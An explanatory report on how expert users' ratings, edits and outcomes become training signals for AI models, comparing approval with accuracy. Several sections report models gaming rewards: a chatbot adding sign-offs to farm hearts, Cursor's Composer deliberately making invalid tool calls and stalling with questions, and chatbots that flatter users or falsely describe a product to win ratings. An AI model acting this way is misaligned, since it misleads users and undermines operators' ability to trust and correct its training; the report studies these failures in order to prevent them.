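# Collecting feedback from expert users so that it rewards accuracy over approval

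## How an expert's rating becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI systems for professional work often ask the professionals who use them to rate the answers. A physician can click a thumbs-up on a suggested diagnosis, give a drafted note three stars out of five, or accept the draft with two words changed. The physician is an expert user, meaning a professional who uses a deployed model in real work while its operator records their reactions. Each reaction is an approval rating, a signal that the user liked or accepted an answer. Operators use approval ratings to find faults, and they can also train the model on them. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers is called learning from human feedback, and it is a standard stage in making large language models.

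Training on ratings makes a model better at getting high ratings, but a physician can like a wrong answer or dislike a correct one. Whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on how closely approval matches correctness in that kind of work, and on what other data the operator collects.

### From the click to the changed model

Suppose a physician asks a model about a patient, and a rating control appears under the answer. Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, puts a star rating and a comments field at the bottom of each note. When the physician submits a rating, the operator stores it with the answer and the preceding conversation. Most of the time nobody submits one, so the operator has to decide how to interpret a missing rating.

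*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of turning ratings into a training signal for Meta's consumer chatbot, where users could attach a heart to an answer. About 0.1% of answers received one. The team coded a heart as 1 and its absence as 0, so an answer that drew no reaction counted the same as one the user disliked. They then assembled a million examples, adding enough answers with hearts to bring their share to 10%.

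Training needs scores for new answers, but stored ratings cover only answers the model has already given. A second model, called a reward model, provides these scores. It is fitted to the stored ratings and predicts how well people would rate a given answer to a question. Han and colleagues built theirs by replacing a small language model's output layer with a classifier. They fitted it with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from what the user did. If the user approved, the penalty is about 0.1 when the predicted probability of approval was 0.9, and about 2.3 when it was 0.1. Over many examples, the total penalty is lowest when the predictions match the real approval rates.

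The other common design asks for comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which spares them from deciding what three stars means. The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y), and it ties the chance that people prefer y to a rival answer y′ to the gap between the two scores:

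P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Larger leads bring the chance closer to 100%, but it never gets there. The chances depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make people's actual picks most probable.

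The formula contains no term for truth, so the scores reflect whatever led raters to choose one answer over another. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank whole models instead of single answers. Clinicians typed in their own questions, read replies from two randomly chosen models and picked one; 357 clinicians made 1,571 such choices among 12 models. Only 153 of the choices came with a written reason. Depth and detail accounted for about a third of these reasons, and accuracy and clinical validity for about a fifth. The reasons come from a small, self-selected group, and a clinician who praises detail may be taking accuracy for granted. Still, a reward model fitted to these choices would be predicting a preference based on several qualities, including accuracy.

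The last step changes the deployed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it has seen, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new model near the old one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as:

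maximise: expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ old model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old model's. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training optimizes more strongly for reward.

The weight a model's training gives to predicted approval affects how it behaves. Han and colleagues trained three versions of their chatbot with fixed weights on helpfulness and safety and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the 0.3 version drew 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score fell. Too much weight on hearts also led the chatbot to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which drew more hearts without improving the answers. A reward model's score can mislead in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 successive versions of a social chat model,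 reports one version whose answers the reward model scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations. When real people used that version, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Both products served the general public, and experts may well click differently, but their clicks become a training signal in the same way.

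### Approval and correctness

An expert may approve or disapprove of an answer whether it is right or wrong. Training on approval has a different effect in each of these four cases.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert approves | Training reinforces a correct answer | Training reinforces an error |
| The expert disapproves | Training discourages a correct answer, such as an unwelcome correction | Training discourages an error |

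An operator who has only a log of ratings knows an answer's row (approved or rejected) but not its column (right or wrong). This hardly matters if nearly all approved answers are right and nearly all rejected ones are wrong. The problem is answers that were approved but wrong or rejected but right, which fall in the top right and bottom left cells. The log doesn't show how many of these there are.

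In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured both approval and accuracy in one deployment in Nairobi, though not on the same items. The tool they studied reads a clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with green meaning no concerns. Its users, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship, rated 12.5% of its 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a random sample of visits. Where the tool's final signal on treatment was green, they found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 33.6% of visits.

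The two percentages are hard to compare. The thumbs ratings cover responses of every colour, and the reviewed visits include some in which the tool ran without showing the clinician anything. Pairs of physician reviewers also agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether a visit contained a treatment error. Even with a generous allowance for this, a log made up almost entirely of thumbs-up ratings coexisted with a good many missed errors.

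Sycophancy is one way of filling the top right cell. Here it means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when that view is wrong or unsupported. Agreeing with a correct view does not count, and neither does a mistake the model would have made without any hint of what the user believed. Shapira and colleagues explicitly treat such mistakes as failures of competence. They also prove under what conditions training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o within days because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI named a newly added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several likely contributors.

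### How an expert user differs from a paid annotator

Much of the human feedback behind language models comes from paid annotators, who judge answers against written guidelines and have no use for the answers. An annotator may be a highly qualified expert. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their comments become rubrics, the written criteria researchers use to score later models. Expert users differ from expert annotators in the situation in which they rate answers.

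Expert users work on real cases, so they have information the model does not. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 encounters. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. A clinician might add a recent laboratory result or something a colleague mentioned. Such an edit may be correct, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to write down information it was never given. In an experiment with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, training on the raw edits increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported and purely personal edits before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the damage.

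Experts also have little time to give feedback. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of feedback on one note-writing product. Clinicians who wrote rubrics spent a median of 18 minutes on each case, at roughly $29.50 per rubric. Users of the live product left 107 comments in three months, which went to engineers as fault reports and were not used to train a reward model. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found written feedback on 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.93%) at a large US hospital system. It came from 55 of 470 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 of the entries. A reward model trained on that feedback would get almost a third of its data from one physician. The operator also cannot assume that physicians were satisfied in the other 99% of encounters,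 because a busy physician may correct an error without reporting it.

The expert has usually formed an opinion before the answer arrives, and often types it into the question. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the answer, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of current models. When the prompt included expert reasoning that listed the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. When the clinician's list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and 29.8 points less in the worst case. Part of the gain probably comes from models simply repeating the clinician's list, and the researchers constructed the clinicians' opinions for the test. Even so, the results show why a stated opinion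 complicates the rating that follows, since the expert is grading an answer that their own view helped shape.

Finally, expert users sign the note and are responsible for the treatment, so they have a strong reason to want the truth. This is perhaps the best reason to trust their ratings over an annotator's. But that responsibility can also make a correction unwelcome. The Nairobi clinics first considered running their tool when a patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. Korom and colleagues report that in testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to go back on it, so the clinics moved the check earlier in the visit.

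### Four kinds of feedback

An operator who wants to learn from experts can collect four kinds of feedback, which differ in cost, delay and how directly they reflect correctness. Approval ratings record whether the expert liked or accepted the answer at the moment of use. Outcome labels record what later happened, such as a biopsy result or a resolved forecast. In an adjudication panel, several experts judge a case separately and then settle their differences by a fixed procedure. Disagreement-weighted sampling selects cases for costly review, with a higher probability the more raters disagree about them.

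### A running example

The following example uses invented numbers to compare these methods on the same cases. Physicians ask a model 1,000 questions and state their own opinion with each. The opinion is right in 850 cases and wrong in 150. When the model agrees with a right opinion, the physician approves 90% of the time. When it agrees with a wrong opinion, approval falls to 75% because some physicians notice that something is wrong. When it corrects a wrong opinion, the physician approves 45% of the time.

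One hypothetical model always agrees with the physician. A second is always accurate, so it agrees with the physician's 850 right opinions and corrects the 150 wrong ones.

| | Model that always agrees | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected approvals where the physician is right (850 questions) | 765 | 765 |
| Expected approvals where the physician is wrong (150 questions) | 112.5 | 67.5 |
| Overall approval | 87.75% | 83.25% |
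| Wrong answers | 0 + 150 = 150 | 0 |

The model with 150 wrong answers has an approval rate 4.5 percentage points higher than the accurate model's. About one in eight of its approvals are for wrong answers, while all of the accurate model's 167.5 expected disapprovals are for correct answers. An operator who compared only approval rates would deploy the less accurate model, and would discover the mistake only by checking the answers.

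The example is more favorable than real life in some respects, since every physician rates every answer and the accurate model never errs, but its result does not depend on the exact figures. The 850 questions on which the physician is right contribute equally to both models' approval, so the agreeing model's lead is the share of wrong opinions, 15%, multiplied by the 30-point difference between approval of agreement and approval of correction. If the physicians were wrong on only 5% of questions, that lead would shrink to 1.5 points. The accurate model would come out ahead only if physicians with a wrong opinion approved of being corrected more often than of being agreed with.

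A better reward model would still favor agreement over correction. On the 150 questions, a model that predicted the physicians' reactions perfectly would give agreement a 75% chance of approval and correction a 45% chance. On the log-odds scale the classifier uses internally, those are scores of about 1.1 and −0.2. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make both scores more precise, but agreement would still score higher.

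## The case for training on expert users' own ratings

In the invented example, physicians approved answers that agreed with them more often than answers that corrected them, which put the less accurate model ahead. People who train on users' reactions can reply that the example leaves out what users do later. A programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion often runs it within minutes, sees it fail and deletes it, and the operator can record the deletion as easily as the acceptance. On this view, reactions from real work carry more information about an answer's value than any judgement an operator could afford to buy, provided the operator collects enough of them and keeps recording after the user's first response.

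### Cost, realism and unwritten knowledge

Expert annotation is slow because the annotator has to learn the case first. Dong (2024) estimates in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that a person may need a whole day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label one suggested completion. Even at the price of the clinicians' rubrics described earlier, 50,000 labelled cases would cost nearly $1.5 million. Expert users already know the case and would do the work anyway, so the operator pays only to store and process what they do. Dong's company, Augment, trained its completion model on the ordinary editing of its own developers and of users who had opted in. It reported that this improved the model as much as doubling its size would have, though it measured the gain on an internal benchmark.

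Users' reactions also come from the tasks they really have. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a benchmark drawn from the company's own engineers' sessions. Its median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public coding benchmarks. Real requests leave out a lot, and the report finds that public benchmark scores track usefulness only loosely. A company can simulate the codebase and the computer quite faithfully, but simulating the person who typed the request is much harder, and feedback from real users makes that simulation unnecessary.

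Supporters think ratings are most useful for capturing what experts know but don't say. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, argues that a professional who is responsible for the result will keep changing a flawed draft until it works, and in doing so will add project conventions and constraints that no annotation guideline contains. The finished code then holds knowledge that its author may never have written down or been able to explain. This argument supports collecting edits more than thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-down records that something was missing without supplying it.

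### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor has published the most detailed account of such a system. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

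0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore affects both what the model suggests and when it suggests nothing. The production reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

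Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions to it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

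Composer is Cursor's agent, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Its main training takes place on simulated tasks, where the reward depends on the code's correctness, brevity and style. Reactions from users come on top of that. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle runs as follows:

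1. Software in the editor records what users do after the current version of Composer responds.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model's weights to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch serious losses of ability.
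5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users, and their reactions feed the next cycle.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Besides its commercial value, this speed helps training, because the method estimates how the current model's behaviour affects its reward and so works best on reactions to that model. Last month's reactions may concern behaviour the model no longer shows, and training on them makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each training step needs a large batch of interactions before progress shows. A hospital department with a few dozen users could use the same method but would wait much longer for each batch.

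Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by randomly giving some users the newly trained version. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, programmers kept more of the code, and persuading them to do that is harder than getting a favorable click.

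### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Training on user reactions twice taught Composer behavior that Cursor didn't want. The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call on a task Composer was likely to fail kept that failure out of the training data. The team says Composer began making such calls deliberately. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

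The second case was subtler because asking a clarifying question is often good behaviour, and a programmer who makes an ambiguous request may well want one. But part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and asking a question postponed both the edit and any penalty for getting it wrong. The reward never penalised asking too many questions, so the share of responses containing an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall on a monitoring chart and changed the reward until the rate settled.

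Jackson and colleagues accept that a live product gives a model more opportunities to cheat than a simulation does, because the model could exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to hide in a live product. In a simulation, a model that games the score gets a higher score, and there is nothing else to compare it with. In a product, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users have work to finish and complain when it doesn't get done.

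That argument works for failures that users notice. A programmer who gets a needless question instead of code knows it at once. But the reward didn't correct the problem in either of Cursor's two cases. Engineers had to step in, and in the second case they noticed the problem from a chart of editing rates. The argument also would not help much with wrong answers that please the reader, which was the problem with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT‑4o update. Cursor's team itself claims only that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

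### Between approval and outcome

The strongest part of Cursor's design is measuring whether edits persist, because this depends on more than the user's approval. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Code that survives has usually been compiled, perhaps tested, and looked over again by the programmer. Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably content, while one who pastes in an error report was not.

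In the previous section's example, physicians with a wrong opinion approved of agreement 75% of the time and of correction 45%. Suppose the operator counts an approval only if it still stands after the following day's work, and that this work exposes some fraction d of the approved errors. Approval of agreement then falls to 75% × (1 − d), which is less than 45% once d is above 40%. Above that threshold, the accurate model scores higher, and the operator doesn't have to ask anyone for a correct answer.

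The size of d depends on the type of work and how long after it the feedback is collected. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, which is enough time for a program to crash but not for someone to discover a security hole. Programmers can also delete correct code because their plans changed. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but easier to interpret as agents take on tasks lasting several hours, because users will be judging finished work.

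Tencent's team went further and used the surviving code as the training target. When its assistant, CodeBuddy, receives a request, the system records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what fills the gap until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. The code in the gap at that point becomes the target answer. A second language model cuts it down to the next logical unit, and further checks remove code with syntax errors, exposed passwords or other bad practices. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users, who sent an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. The main training set had 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests.

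Over five months the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, though the team was revising its methods throughout, so the comparison is not clean. Among outside users, the newly trained model also did better than its predecessor (37.55% against 25.01%). The assistant's share of all new code inside the company rose by less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that some of the extra acceptance came from making fewer or smaller suggestions. These figures all measure adoption, and Dong and colleagues concede that the surviving code may be a quick hack that the programmer meant to replace. They say later versions will need a separate check on quality.

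An operator with a log of edits also has to decide whether to treat each edit as a demonstration of the right answer, a preference for the edited version over the original, or a score based on how much the user changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares methods of these kinds in theory and in tests. No single method was always best, and a simple combination of them worked best in both domains tested.

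GitHub Copilot's team had the same signals but used them differently. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward that comes from an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. The team uses people's reactions afterwards, to choose which model to release. It compares how many suggestions people accept or dismiss, and how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. One of its experiments shows a risk in rewarding reactions directly. Without changing the model, the team stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. A reward based on dismissals would have penalized the model for the editor's behavior. Cursor's supporters could answer that Copilot's criteria were distilled from what developers had liked and disliked in earlier models,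 so ratings still entered the reward, though later and through someone's summary of them.

### Feedback in what programmers type

Experts rarely press rating buttons, but their follow-up messages can show what they thought of an answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional developers using an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. A language model rated the sentiment of each message that followed an answer on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of all turns, whereas only 0.6% had a thumbs rating.

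Around 7% of turns in the messages were negative and 1% were positive, whereas nearly all the thumbs ratings in the Nairobi clinics described earlier were positive. The users and tools have little in common, so the contrast proves nothing by itself. A plausible reason for it is that dissatisfied programmers have to write again to get the job done, while satisfied ones move on. An operator who reads follow-up messages will therefore find complaints that the rating button misses.

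When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the automatic label matched theirs 75% of the time. But their labels record how the developer seemed to feel, which Nam and colleagues say is not the same as correctness, since a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Developers with a better average sentiment were only slightly more likely to keep using the tool (a correlation of 0.15). Pasted error messages often made the classifier report anger, so the Google team removed them and classified only the developer's own words. Cursor instead treats pasted errors as reliable evidence that the agent failed. Cursor's choice is better for an operator who cares about accuracy, because an error message comes from the program and doesn't depend on the developer's mood.

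The researchers propose the method mainly as a filter for finding conversations worth studying or adding to a training set. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) takes a related approach to comparing coding agents. It collects users' ratings, trains a model to predict satisfaction, and combines the real ratings with predicted ones, so a comparison needs fewer people to respond.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

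Meta's chatbot experiment, described earlier, is the most complete public test of whether a model can predict users' reactions and whether training can then increase them. Its users were the general public, so it supports the method more than any claim about experts.

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and chose hearts, which had the strongest positive link to users returning in the second week. When the finished reward model compared an answer that had received a heart with one that had not, it scored the hearted answer higher about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole models. The team used it to score how ten versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, answered a fixed set of 10,000 prompts.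 The scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when each version went live. An operator with such a reward model can predict how users will react to a new chatbot model before releasing it.

Users give thumbs and hearts to single answers, whereas a Bradley–Terry model needs comparisons. On a public dataset of comparisons, the team discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the other. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 3%, so an operator loses little by using the ratings a product already collects.

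The problems began when the team trained the chatbot to raise its score. The team kept the reward weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
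| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25 gap in helpfulness score between the first and last rows corresponds to annotators preferring the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but modest loss. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, and the new chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

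Rare signals give uncertain results even at this scale. A million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts, and the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from just under 1% to about 19%. Few professional products could run a test that large.

The team found that its own reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is the most serious limit for anyone who wants accuracy. The team concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for tone and style. Supporters of ratings can fairly say that this is a fault of heart reactions, which cluster around companionship and personal writing, and that an edit that a programmer keeps is a different kind of evidence. The value of ratings therefore depends mostly on the choice of signal, and a high correlation with future reactions does not show whether those reactions were worth having.

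### Clinical and legal products

Outside programming, companies have said less about what they do with professionals' reactions. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, offers an AI scribe to more than 25,000 clinicians and pharmacists. Its vice president for AI, Daniel Yang, told Good Morning America that the technology was learning from regular physician visits. He did not say which data changed the model or whether they included physicians' corrections.

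Edits to clinical notes would be harder to use than edits to code. In a pilot of an AI scribe, Taylor (2026) found that the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, with a median of 9%. Yet 94.7% of the notes had no significant error, so much of the heavy editing must reflect personal style. A system that treated every changed word as a fault would learn mostly from the physicians with the strongest style preferences. An error in a note also doesn't cause a crash, as one in code can, so it can stay in the record just as a correct sentence would. Whether text is left unchanged is therefore a much less useful signal for notes than for code.

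Written comments can still contain the local knowledge that supporters value. Among the safety-related comments that Dai and colleagues grouped by topic, 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, and these seem to reflect one prolific specialist. Some said that notes lacked the sleep center's phone number. A general guideline for clinical notes would not include that request, and a model trained on the comments without regard to who wrote them might add the number to cardiologists' notes too.

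The clearest public example for legal work uses feedback from programmers. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July for coding, legal and financial tasks, was the first joint model from SpaceXAI and Cursor. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on users' interactions with codebases and software tools. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which gives the two a lasting reason to share such data. Training on records of people at work differs from rewarding a model for their approval, and neither company has described a reward based on lawyers' reactions. Lawyers benefit from this data only to the extent that habits the model learned from programmers carry over to legal drafting, which has no software tests to reveal a mistaken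 approval quickly.

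## The case for waiting for outcomes

Some mistaken approvals are discovered within an hour, when a program crashes, but a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months. People who favour outcome labels think the operator should wait anyway, because an immediate rating is partly a guess about the future. A physician who approves a treatment plan at the end of a visit is predicting that the patient will do well on it. The physician bases that prediction partly on the model's answer, so training on the rating rewards answers that make the physician optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified. Outcome labels such as biopsy results avoid this problem because they don't depend on how persuasive the answer was.

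In the running example, approval ratings favoured the model that always agrees. If the operator credits only answers that later events confirm, that model scores 85% and the accurate model 100%. This calculation doesn't depend on how physicians react to being corrected. It does assume that every case has a known outcome, but biopsy results exist only for patients whom someone decided to biopsy.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

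Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this argument into mathematical form and tested it. The title stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They start from the user's utility, meaning how well things turn out for the user after acting on the advice, and distinguish two ways of estimating it:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is the utility the user can expect in that state, given what they decide to do. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability assigned by a world model, a separate predictor that is never given the conversation. Good advice raises both values by leading to better decisions. But the assistant can also raise the foresight value just by changing what the user believes, which doesn't affect w(s).

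Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant falsely describes a 4K set as 8K and leaves the shopper 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the foresight value, so training on it rewards the assistant for lying.

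The theory also covers how long to wait. If each period's consequences count for 10% less than those of the period before, the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks by 10% with each extra period observed, so waiting 22 periods removes about 90% of it.

### An adviser trained with and without hindsight

Liang and colleagues had a chatbot help customers in an online shop, recommend restaurants and advise on online courses. The chatbot could see a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. Every customer had an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the table didn't show whether some options met it.

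A customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement had a utility of −1. For any other purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The training used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. This model played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the consequences and judged the service. It interacted with two chatbots at a time and picked the better one, which produced 10,000 training comparisons for each job. Under immediate feedback it chose as soon as the interaction ended, while under partial hindsight it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement. The table shows the online shop results for one chatbot,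 built on the small model Llama-2-7B.

| Feedback used in training | World model | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | none | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Most of those customers still gave the chatbot five out of five. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which did have 8K resolution.

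A simulated outcome is only another model's prediction, but the chatbot can't push its errors in a convenient direction, as it can with a rating, because the world model never receives the chatbot's claims. The bottom row of the table supports this, since utility was still positive when a much weaker world model simulated outcomes less accurately. These outcomes were easy to simulate, though, because the table of features determined most of them. There is no such table for how a patient would have done on another drug, and if a world model were wrong about medicine, training on its simulations would pass those errors to the assistant even if the assistant had no way to exploit them.

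Hindsight also covers only the option the customer chose, so it can expose a false claim about that option but miss an omission about the others. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, found that it had the racks and had no reason to complain.

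Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated it twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no further information.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
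| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

An operator who saw only the top row would have judged the two chatbots equal. Participants' immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with how well those participants had done. The participants were members of the public who spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and knew only what the chatbot told them about the products. Experts can check more of what they read, so their expectations would probably be harder to raise this far.

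Training on shopping conversations alone also changed the chatbots' behaviour on other tasks. The average score on a set of hallucination tests, where higher is better, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A sycophancy test showed smaller differences in the same direction. The model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

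### Scoring a stated probability

Many real outcomes are a plain yes or no, while the best answer available beforehand is a probability. A tumour is malignant or it isn't, but a careful reader of the scan may only be able to say 70%. To train on such outcomes, the operator needs a rule for scoring the 70% once the result is in. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

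Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Consider a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. By saying 70%, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% gives no penalty seven times in ten and the maximum penalty of 1 the other three times, for an expected 0.30. Saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25. For any belief q and any stated probability p, the expected penalty works out as:

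(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than what one believes, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty in the event, which the forecaster can't reduce. Forecasters therefore expect to score best by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the same property makes such rules useful for scoring human experts.

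A plain right-or-wrong reward pushes a model towards certainty even when the event is uncertain. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the event has a 70% chance. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always answers "yes", its expected reward is 0.70, so training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for making decisions, corrects this by subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave its answer. A right answer then gets 0.1 if the model gave it 90% and 0.4 if the model gave it 60%, while a wrong answer at 90% gets −0.9. When the model gives "yes" exactly 70%, either answer has an expected reward of zero, so the push towards certainty stops. On average, these updates lower the Brier score.

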